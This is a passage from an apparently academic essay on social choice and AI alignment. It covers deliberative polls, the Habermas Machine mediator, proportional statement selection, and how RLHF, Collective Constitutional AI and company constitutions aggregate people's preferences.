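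*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests that ordinary comparison data can hide differences in people's values. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. If a developer asks people to choose between two answers that express much the same values, the developer can't learn from their choices that some would have preferred a more traditional answer and others a more secular one. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted models to produce deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons among them for the Community Alignment dataset. Much of the agreement in earlier data may have come from the narrow choice of answers, as it can in an election between similar parties.

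Some preferences still appear to be widely shared in these studies. Most people would rather save more lives than fewer, and hardly anyone asks an AI to deceive them. People disagree more when two aims conflict or when they have to say exactly what an aim requires. An AI could probably learn the shared preferences from data like these, but they would not cover much of what it had to decide.

### What agreement between rules can show

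The choice between two voting rules matters less when they nearly always pick the same winner. A city choosing between instant runoff and a Condorcet method can expect the same result in about 99% of elections like those Graham-Squire and McCune studied, so it might reasonably choose whichever is easier to explain.

The two rules picked the same winner in 179 elections, so those elections provide no evidence about which rule was right in Burlington and Alaska, where they disagreed. Peltola won Alaska's seat because Alaskans had voted in 2020 to use instant runoff.

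## Experiments on whether discussion reveals or produces agreement

Elections and surveys mostly record opinions that people have never had to explain to anyone who disagrees. If people share an objective they haven't yet put into words, discussion should bring it out. Researchers have therefore measured people's views before and after discussion, at first with human moderators and more recently with an AI mediator.

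### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider an issue. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups under neutral moderators, put questions to panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the interview questions again.

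List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine of these polls, in which people ranked three to five options on a total of 13 issues. They asked whether discussion brought preferences closer to being single-peaked, meaning that everyone's ranking fits the same left-to-right line of options. For each issue, they found the line that fits the most participants. The score, S, is the proportion of participants it fits. Some line always fits part of the group, so if nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least 0.67 with three options, 0.33 with four and 0.13 with five.

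| Issues | Number | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention: electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Some attention: goals for electricity supply in Texas | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Much attention: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

S rose by an average of 0.10 across all 13 issues. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on how far the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue have an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. S hardly changed on subjects the public had long debated. The margins of error are rough because the best-fitting line can change between the two interviews.

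Participants did not generally come to agree. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results, which gives roughly the chance that two random participants have the same favourite. This chance fell on nine of the 13 issues. Before discussion in the poll for SWEPCO, a Texas utility, 103 of the 149 people with a single favourite chose wind or solar power. Afterwards, 115 of 224 chose conservation, 65 chose wind or solar, and the rest chose fossil fuels or buying power from elsewhere. S rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while the chance that two people shared a favourite fell from 0.52 to 0.37.

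The hundred people from the first section, whose majorities form a cycle, show how a shared line can make majority rule coherent while people still disagree. Only the 25 who rank the projects C, A, B don't fit a line running from A through B to C. Suppose a discussion convinces everyone that B is a halfway house between A and C, as natural gas lies between coal and wind power in both cost and pollution. The 25 still like C best but now put B second. Nobody's favourite has changed, yet B now beats A by 60 to 40 and still beats C by 75 to 25. The cycle has gone, and B is the Condorcet winner. (Plurality voting still elects A.)

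Every issue in the polls already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so although discussion made cycles less likely, there were no actual cycles for it to remove. It changed the winner on eight of the 13 issues, so asking participants what they wanted would often have given a different answer after the discussion than before it.

One could reply that Sunday's answer is better because it is better informed. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 percentage points, and S rose by 0.15 among those who knew the most at the end but by only 0.05 among the rest. An experiment within the New Haven poll also links the change to discussion. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, S for tax sharing rose largely or entirely while that group discussed it. This is good evidence that discussion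 gives preferences more structure, but it does not show whether people discovered an order already implicit in their views or learned one from the briefing materials and each other.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other, because everything passed through the mediator:

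1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A reward model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one statement.
3. The system repeats step 2 to get several statements. The group members rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
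4. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and selects among them in the same way, and the members rank the results.
5. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These amateur mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. In this version of the task, which had no critiques, participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they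 summarised the group's opinions.

Participants chose the statement revised after their critiques about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, they preferred revisions that took account of their critiques to revisions that ignored them. The revised statements also gave minority opinions more weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the text put the weight of their opinions at 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

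The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. After mediation, this gap grew by about eight points on average. If one person joins the majority in a group split three to two, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

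### The voting rule inside the mediator

The Habermas Machine does on a small scale what an AI with a good world model would do for humanity. It predicts each person's preferences, then combines them using a rule that its designers had to choose. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, reports that the simulated election in step 2 did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement.

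The Schulze method compares two options by the chains of majority victories that lead from one to the other. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and the option with the stronger chain ranks higher. In the original version of the hundred people, A beats B with 65 votes. B can reach A only through C. B beats C with 75 votes and C beats A with 60, so B's chain has a strength of 60. A therefore ranks above B, and the same comparison places A above C. The Schulze method picks A, whereas the Borda count picked B. For the 55 ballots, it picks E, the Condorcet winner, whereas the Borda count picked D.

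The designers had a good reason to choose the Schulze method, which prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. But an earlier version of the system used other rules, ranging from maximising the group's average approval to considering only the least satisfied member. Suppose four people rate one statement 6 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 2, while a second statement gets 5 from the four and 4 from the fifth. The average and the Schulze method both favour the first statement, but a rule that considers only the least satisfied member favours the second. The designers' choice of rule would therefore determine which statement the group read as its common ground.

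Larger groups would require more choices of this kind. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. If each stage simply followed the majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the outcome: six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises, so it might avoid such an extreme result, but how people are assigned to tables could still affect the outcome.

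Much of the later criticism is about the system's purpose. A post on Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews two objections from 2025. Volpe argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's understanding of deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the system's target, training data and aggregation method all contain judgments about what deliberation is for. The example of the two statements supports the point about aggregation.

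The 2024 study also acknowledges that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Five people could all approve of a paragraph saying that some of them want a lower voting age and others don't. Strong endorsement of a group statement is therefore weak evidence that the group's members want the same thing.

### Statements that represent different parts of a group

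Another approach tries to represent disagreement without settling it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and Parkes, 2023) uses a language model to produce a list of statements that represents a population's views in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The model looks for the statement with the highest approval from its 20th-keenest supporter. The procedure assigns that statement to its 20 keenest supporters, sets them aside and repeats the search with everyone else.

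If the model always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings correctly, the procedure guarantees that no 20 people would all rate some missing statement at, say, 6 or more while all rating their assigned statements below 6. If there were 20 such people, all of them would still have been available when the procedure assigned a statement to the first of them, and all would have rated the missing statement at least 6. The procedure would therefore have picked a statement that its own 20 supporters all rated at least 6. The first person was one of those supporters, which contradicts the assumption that they rated their assigned statement below 6.

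In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a list of five statements. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that participants in this research liked the full procedure's statements about as much as those a language model wrote directly. The procedure's main advantage is therefore its guarantee, which depends on how well the model approximates the two idealised steps.

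The trial shows that a short list can represent people who disagree about abortion. It doesn't identify a collective objective, since a government writing one law would still have to combine the five statements. The method could help test for one, though. If people shared a position they had failed to articulate, a single statement should satisfy nearly everyone, and adding four more should make little difference.

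### Why more agreement fits both explanations

Suppose a group splits three to two over whether to imprison fewer people, and after an hour of mediation all five say yes. Perhaps they shared an aim, such as reducing crime at a reasonable cost, and the discussion corrected two people's mistakes about how to achieve it. Or perhaps the two who changed their answer found the group's statement well written, disliked being in the minority, or had no firm view until the mediation led them to form one. Under either explanation, agreement would rise and people would sincerely endorse the result, so these observations don't favour either.

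The measure of agreement in the Habermas Machine study ignores which side a group moves towards. Suppose we draw random groups of five from an evenly divided population, and everyone in each group adopts the view that most of its members held at the start. Average agreement within groups rises from 37.5 to 100, but half the groups are now unanimously in favour and half unanimously against, so the population is as divided as before.

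Even when most groups move in the same direction, they may only be amplifying the majority they started with. If 60% of a population says yes, 68% of random groups of five will have a majority for yes. If every group then adopted its majority's view, overall support would rise from 60% to 68%, even if the discussions revealed no underlying agreement. Real groups do move toward their majorities to some extent. In the main experiments with the Habermas Machine, the majority grew in roughly 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

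Revel and Pénigaud reject the idea that discussion could uncover a collective will that exists independently of any procedure. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people reflect, without treating the summaries as binding. That is prudent while the evidence is ambiguous, but researchers could test whether different procedures lead people to the same conclusions.

### A test that would separate the explanations

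Researchers could take one question and randomly assign people to many groups that have no contact with each other. Some groups would have a human mediator, some would have AI mediators with different training and different voting rules, and some would talk without a mediator. They would also vary the order of the questions and the briefing materials. Afterwards, members of every group would rate the other groups' final statements without knowing where they came from.

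If discussion reveals a shared objective, people should endorse the statements other groups write about as strongly as their own. Groups that started with opposite majorities should reach the same conclusion, whoever mediated. If discussion produces agreement, the statements should vary with the mediator, the order of the questions or the initial majority. Groups could appear to agree only because their statements are vague, so each group should also apply its statement to specific cases, such as which prisoners to release early.

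The test must also control for persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. A single persuasive mediator could lead every group to the same conclusion, and it would look as if discussion had revealed agreement that already existed. Using several mediators helps only if they don't share a bias, and AI systems with similar training data may well share one. Researchers could therefore show some groups an equally polished statement that argues for a different conclusion. If people move towards that one just as readily, the quality of the writing probably explains the shift.

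If all the groups converged on the same objective, something the procedures had in common could still have produced the agreement. This would be less plausible the more the procedures differed. An objective that people reached under every reasonable procedure would be much closer to a fact about them than to a choice by whoever ran the discussion. To show this for humanity, the groups would have to come from many countries.

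Some existing studies contain parts of this design. Five of the Texas polls asked customers of different utilities to rank the same four broad policies. List and colleagues report results for each poll, which allow a comparison they don't make.

| Utility | Majority winner before | Majority winner after | Best-fitting line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | Renewables | Conservation | Fossil, renewables, conservation, buying |
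| CPL | Renewables | Conservation | Renewables, conservation, fossil, buying |
| Entergy | Renewables | Conservation | Fossil, conservation, renewables, buying |
| HL&P | Renewables | Renewables | Fossil, renewables, conservation, buying |
| SPS | Conservation | Conservation | Renewables, conservation, fossil, buying |

In three of the four polls that began with renewables, separate samples moved to conservation, as one would expect if people were learning something true about their own aims. But the lines that best describe their disagreements became less alike. Before the discussions, the same line fitted best in four of the five polls, and afterwards the polls had three different best-fitting lines. With about 200 people in each poll, chance could account for some of this. The polls all used the same format, so they can't show whether a different kind of discussion would also have favoured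 conservation.

The Habermas Machine study comes closer with its virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population met online in small groups over three weeks. Every group discussed the same nine questions. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. The evidence was strong for two of the five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net-zero emissions, and views on Brexit did not move.

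If discussion amplified the majority view, that could explain much of the change on prisons. It explains the change on asylum less easily, because fewer than half of participants supported easier entry at the start, although some of the others may have been neutral. The researchers also checked whether groups moved towards a position when the AI's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against a biased mediator, but the check measured only which side the statements favoured, not how persuasive they were.

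All the groups in the assembly used the same mediator, and the analysis compared people's ratings before and after discussion, not the statements the groups approved. Two groups could both move towards imprisoning fewer people even if one approved a statement about shorter sentences and the other approved one about treating addiction. The researchers have published their questions and participant data, so anyone could begin by checking whether different groups approved the same proposals.

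## How AI developers have aggregated people's preferences

The Habermas Machine combines people's preferences using a voting rule that its designers chose and published. Developers who fit one reward model to many people's choices also combine those people's judgments, though they seldom describe this as a vote.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides the designer's task into deciding who counts (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). For example, a democracy gives standing to eligible voters, measures their values by their votes, and combines the votes by a rule such as first-past-the-post.

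Baum argues that designers can't make these decisions by consulting society's aggregate values, because those values depend on the decisions. Suppose a town of 60 adults and 40 teenagers is deciding whether teenagers should have a say in how an AI tutor behaves. The adults oppose the idea by 35 to 25, and all the teenagers support it. The proposal fails if only adults vote but passes by 65 to 35 if everyone does. Each electorate votes for its own membership, so neither result can show which electorate was the right one.

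There are moral reasons to count everybody the AI will affect. Developers could also abuse each decision about whose views to count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum gives the examples of counting only allies, asking loaded questions and gerrymandering.

In 2024 Baum thought that AI systems built to follow society's aggregate values were uncommon and mainly for research. That may be true of systems with this explicit aim, but ordinary chatbot training already involves all three decisions. The table covers standard RLHF, two exercises in public consultation, and the constitutions that companies write for their own models. (A constitution here is a written set of principles for an AI's behaviour.)

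| Practice | Who counts | Question and options | How the answers are combined | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Paid annotators | Which of two AI answers better meets a criterion, such as helpfulness | A reward model fitted to everyone's choices, or to the majority's choice on each pair | The developer |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults who had heard of generative AI | Whether they agree with proposed rules; they can also add rules | Rules ranked by agreement across opinion groups, with the top 95 ideas kept | The researchers |
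| OpenAI's public input, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How OpenAI's models should behave | OpenAI compares the answers with its own rules and revises them | OpenAI |
| Company-written constitutions | The company's staff and anyone they consult | No fixed question | The staff's judgment | The company |

### Paid annotators and majority labels

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. They suggest that developers could instead choose a representative group, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives.

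Conitzer and colleagues also ask how annotators' judgments relate to their preferences. A vegetarian who has to pick the more helpful of two answers about roasting beef may choose the better recipe while wishing that nobody would use it. The developer who wrote the criterion has then influenced the result more than the annotator's own values have. Having annotators apply a set criterion is a reasonable way to check quality, but the resulting data are weak evidence of what even the annotators want from AI.

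When annotators disagree, many developers keep only the majority's label before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to using the Copeland rule.

Suppose the hundred people from the first section are comparing three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. If the developer trains on the actual shares of the vote, the reward model reproduces the Borda count and puts B first. If the developer trains on majority labels, the reward model learns only that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward, and training doesn't steer the AI towards any of them.

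When majority preferences don't form a cycle, majority labels make people look more united than they are. In the 55-ballot example, E beat D by 28 to 27. The majority label records a win for E, just as it would if all 55 people had preferred E. If the reward model can score each answer freely, it can always fit such labels better by widening the gap between their scores, because no recorded choice favours D. The size of the gap then depends on technical details, such as when training stops.

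Majority labels lose more information when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Suppose that on each of a thousand prompts about raising children, the same 60% of annotators want secular advice and the other 40% want religious advice. The majority labels would favor secular advice on all thousand prompts, exactly as they would if no annotator wanted religious advice.

Using the majority's label suits questions of fact, where minority answers are usually mistakes. But it discards all minority answers, whether they are careless mistakes about a date or considered views about religion.

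Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF without majority labels leaves each person as well off, on average, as if the developer had drawn an annotator at random for every prompt and followed that annotator's choice. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the prompts in use resemble those in training, and that the AI picks between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. If annotators choose reliably and all have the same chance of being drawn on every prompt, the random draw is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides.

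A random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, is fair to minorities in that a 40% minority gets its way 40% of the time. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, either. Developers usually give up both properties in later training, when they push the AI harder towards whichever answer has the highest reward.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human comparisons with an AI's judgments based on written principles. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages. In one, the AI repeatedly revises its latest answer to fit a principle drawn from a list. In the other, a model is given two answers and some of the principles, and the probability that it picks each answer becomes training data for the reward model.

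In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the principles for an AI chatbot. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure and lists the subjective decisions it required.

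They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools could not match by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom the technology would affect.

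Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 to start with, seven of which came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the average per statement.)

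The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution would not enable the model to report anything. That was a sensible technical decision, but people who agreed with the statement had still expressed a wish about what AI should do.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

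consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

A statement scores high only if most people in both groups agree with it. The paper gives group sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the sample of 1,002 but are close enough for an illustration. Suppose 99% of the larger group and 66% of the smaller one agree with one statement, and 86% of each group agree with another.

| Statement | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
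|---|---|---|
| 99% of the larger group, 66% of the smaller | 87% | 0.65 |
| 86% of each group | 86% | 0.74 |

The lowest score in the public constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included. If the software had treated everybody as one group, the first would have ranked higher. How the software divides people into groups is therefore part of the aggregation rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates the protection for the smaller group. A statement can score 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it. But the protection covers only groups that the software detects. If 100 of the 708 people in the larger group rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.86.

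Huang and colleagues used the 95 most widely supported ideas from the public because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They expected training to work best with a constitution of similar length, and they wanted a fair comparison between the two constitutions. They write that there was "no particular 'true' reference point for the threshold". They also considered keeping every statement and giving the more popular ones more influence in training.

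The researchers also merged similar public statements, because an idea that appears in more principles comes up more often in training. Anthropic's constitution, for example, used the word "harmless" six times. Merging seems fairer than letting an idea's influence depend on how many ways people had found to say it.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and on contentious topics it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. Lower bias is an improvement, but the study didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so it is unclear how much the public's input affected the model's behaviour.

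Huang and colleagues argue that designers should state which public they are consulting, because otherwise people may assume that the results apply to everyone. They did not claim to have found humanity's values.

### OpenAI's survey and constitutions written by companies

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI tested public consultation in pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the pilots led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

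OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a further survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with the Spec and found that they largely agreed with it. OpenAI then decided which of the disagreements called for a revision and changed the Spec accordingly.

The agreement is some evidence that people's wishes for AI overlap, but people may find a set of rules acceptable and still prefer another set that nobody has shown them. A thousand participants may be enough to estimate a global average, but they are too few to show whether the people of a small country agree with it. If the sample had matched the distribution of the world's population, a country of eight million would have had one participant.

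Most of the rules in such documents still come from the companies. Conitzer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers, who said they built the first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a more settled process, in which the company combines background values with explicit rules and revises individual parts as it learns from users, new capabilities and public feedback.

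Written principles have a clear advantage over a reward model fitted to thousands of private choices, because outsiders can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this makes it much easier for the public to understand and debate the values that go into a model. It also notes that many of the principles draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, which gives principles drawn from it some claim to wide agreement. But governments cast those votes, and much of Africa and Asia was then under colonial rule.

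A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI still requires combining preferences, because somebody has to choose the principles and somebody or something has to resolve conflicts between them. For instance, honesty and preventing harm may conflict when a user asks what dose of a medicine would be dangerous. Two companies could publish these same two principles and train models that answer the user differently.

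Developers have also consulted the public on only a small part of what they decide. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could vote on how a chatbot should speak, but not on whether Anthropic should build one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier decisions on which people's preferences may conflict, including whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, which architecture to use and what to train the system to do. According to the paper, a small number of people typically make these decisions centrally.

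### Whose values alignment papers use

Researchers often leave the same decisions unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values an AI should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated answers, usually fewer than 100. (The review also puts the share of papers with human raters that omit this number at 77%, which doesn't fit, because it would leave at most about 21 papers that give it.)

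Some developers have said openly whose preferences they used. In 2022, the OpenAI researchers who applied RLHF to GPT-3 wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", as quoted by Smart and colleagues.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Much of that agreement could have come from chance, since most papers got the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it used, with a kappa of 0.30.

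The sample also favoured research that relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and looked at the most cited work that referred to them. A paper about a faster training algorithm may also have no reason to say whose preferences should count. The omission matters more when a developer uses the algorithm and describes the result as aligned with human values. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

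### Four sets of real preferences

If different rules gave nearly the same results, leaving the rule unstated would do little harm. *Algorithmic Impact*, the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues that the section on strength of preference introduced, applies several rules to the same recorded choices. The data cover four subjects:

- Kidney allocation: people chose between two patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained.
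- Food distribution: 19 people with a stake in a food charity each made 45 choices about where to send donations.
- Language-model answers: 2,387 people compared answers from the Community Alignment dataset.
- Trolley problems: people made choices on the Moral Machine website about whom a driverless car should save.

The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then calculated how well each person would fare under different rules compared with always tossing a coin between the two options. The table shows how much lower the total gain is under a random dictatorship than under the utilitarian rule. It also shows the average majority margin, which is higher when people's choices are more lopsided, and how often the estimated weights correctly predicted choices that were not used to estimate them.

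| Subject | Total gain lost under a random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour but differed over how much. On trolley problems and language-model answers, they often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. But the loss was larger for food than for language-model answers, so agreeing on which features count in an option's favour isn't enough to prevent losses. For example, two people may both want to help poorer areas and nearer ones, yet choose differently when the poorer area is further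 away.

The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The estimated weights predicted only 60% of people's choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the predictions were worse than giving every choice a probability of one-half. Poor estimates can make people look more divided than they are, so some of the 41.8% may come from noise.

The average also hides how individuals fare. For language-model answers, the utilitarian rule, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore tested rules that maximise the total while keeping every person above a floor. Such a rule works like a utilitarian one that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. It protected those people, but the average gain fell as the floor rose. A small number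 of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the loss to everyone else.

The researchers also estimated who gains or loses when another person's data are included in the calculation, and averaged these effects by demographic group. When they split each person's choices into two random halves and repeated the calculation, the results for pairs of people correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for language-model answers and 0.08 for trolley problems. Averages over many people should be steadier than that, but the data are still too limited to support firm conclusions about groups, including how much any particular group loses under RLHF.

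### Whether another rule would have made a different model

A developer could object that the aggregation rule matters less than this discussion implies. Developers choose rules that need little compute, are stable in training and are easy to implement, and another rule might have produced much the same model. Burns and others go further in a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, assuming that nobody needs to solve the problem of combining values before aligning a highly capable research AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

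The losses in the table are weaker evidence against this objection than they look. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and all care equally. Always giving the popular answer beats a coin toss by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 per person. A random dictatorship gives the popular answer only 80% of the time, so it gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 40% less. Majority voting, the Borda count and the utilitarian rule all rank the popular answer first. The loss comes from sometimes giving the other answer, and a developer could avoid it without changing which answer ranks first.

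In election data, too, rules that use whole rankings usually pick the same winner. The choice between such rules will hardly matter for the many prompts where nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The assumption by Burns and colleagues is also plausible for the narrow aim of avoiding catastrophe, because almost everyone shares it.

The objection is much weaker for rules with different purposes. A rule that guarantees everyone a minimum gives some people a better result than the utilitarian rule but lowers the average benefit, so switching between them redistributes the benefits. Majority labels and vote shares also treat a permanent minority differently, even when they rank the same answer first. A developer with vote shares can see that 40% of annotators wanted religious advice and decide to offer it on request, while a developer with only majority labels has no record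 of those annotators' preference.

Whose preferences developers collect and how they measure them may matter more than how they aggregate them. If all the annotators live in one country, no way of counting their choices will reveal what people elsewhere want. A better aggregation rule also won't recover preferences that annotators couldn't express because the answers they compared were too similar.

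A developer could test the objection directly by training several models on the same people's choices, using a different rule to combine those choices for each model. The Anthropic experiment instead compared models trained on two constitutions. Both models were equally good at mathematics, where people's values hardly affect which answers are correct, but they handled contentious topics differently. This suggests looking for the effects of different rules on contentious topics, which make up a small part of most standard tests.

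## Proposals for deciding when the aggregation rule is itself disputed

A developer might train several models with different aggregation rules and find that they handle contentious topics differently. The developer would still have to release one of them, and the people affected might disagree about which rule was right. Theorists have proposed several ways to proceed. Some would remove the need to choose a rule, while others would replace that choice with one that may be easier to defend.

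### Letting people choose the rule

The democratic answer is to let people vote on the rule. But that vote also needs a rule, and if people dispute that one too, they need another vote. The regress stops if nearly everyone agrees on the rule at some level. For example, two people who want different presidents may both accept their constitution's method of election.

Agreement is harder to reach when people know what each rule would select. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that voters often prefer whichever rule benefits their candidate. Suppose the hundred people from the first section know that plurality voting would fund A, the Borda count B and the two-stage vote C, and that they care only about the result. Then the 40 who rank the projects A, B, C will rank the procedures plurality, Borda, two-stage, and the other 60 will convert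 their rankings in the same way. A plurality vote on the procedures picks plurality voting, a Borda count picks the Borda count, and a two-stage vote in the same order picks the two-stage vote, so the group still has no agreed procedure.

At a 2010 workshop, 22 specialists used approval voting to choose the best voting procedure. Approval voting won with 15 approvals, and plurality voting got none.

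In 2000, the economist Semih Koray asked which rules would always select themselves. In his test, a rule is used to choose from a list containing itself and some rivals, and everyone ranks the rules by what they would select. Plurality voting fails the test for the 55 ballots if its only rival is the Borda count, because plurality would elect A, the Borda count would elect D, and 37 of the 55 people prefer D. The Borda count fails against a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, E, because 28 people prefer E to D.

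A rule that elects the Condorcet winner also fails when majorities form a cycle. Whatever option it picks, a majority prefers another, so the rule loses to a rival that would pick that other option. Koray proved that with three or more options, dictatorships are the only rules that always choose themselves, treat all options alike and respect unanimity. He and Arkadii Slinko later found that other rules can meet these conditions if the list of rival rules leaves out inefficient ones. This weakens Koray's result, but it makes the outcome depend on who draws up the list.

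### Combining people's views about procedures

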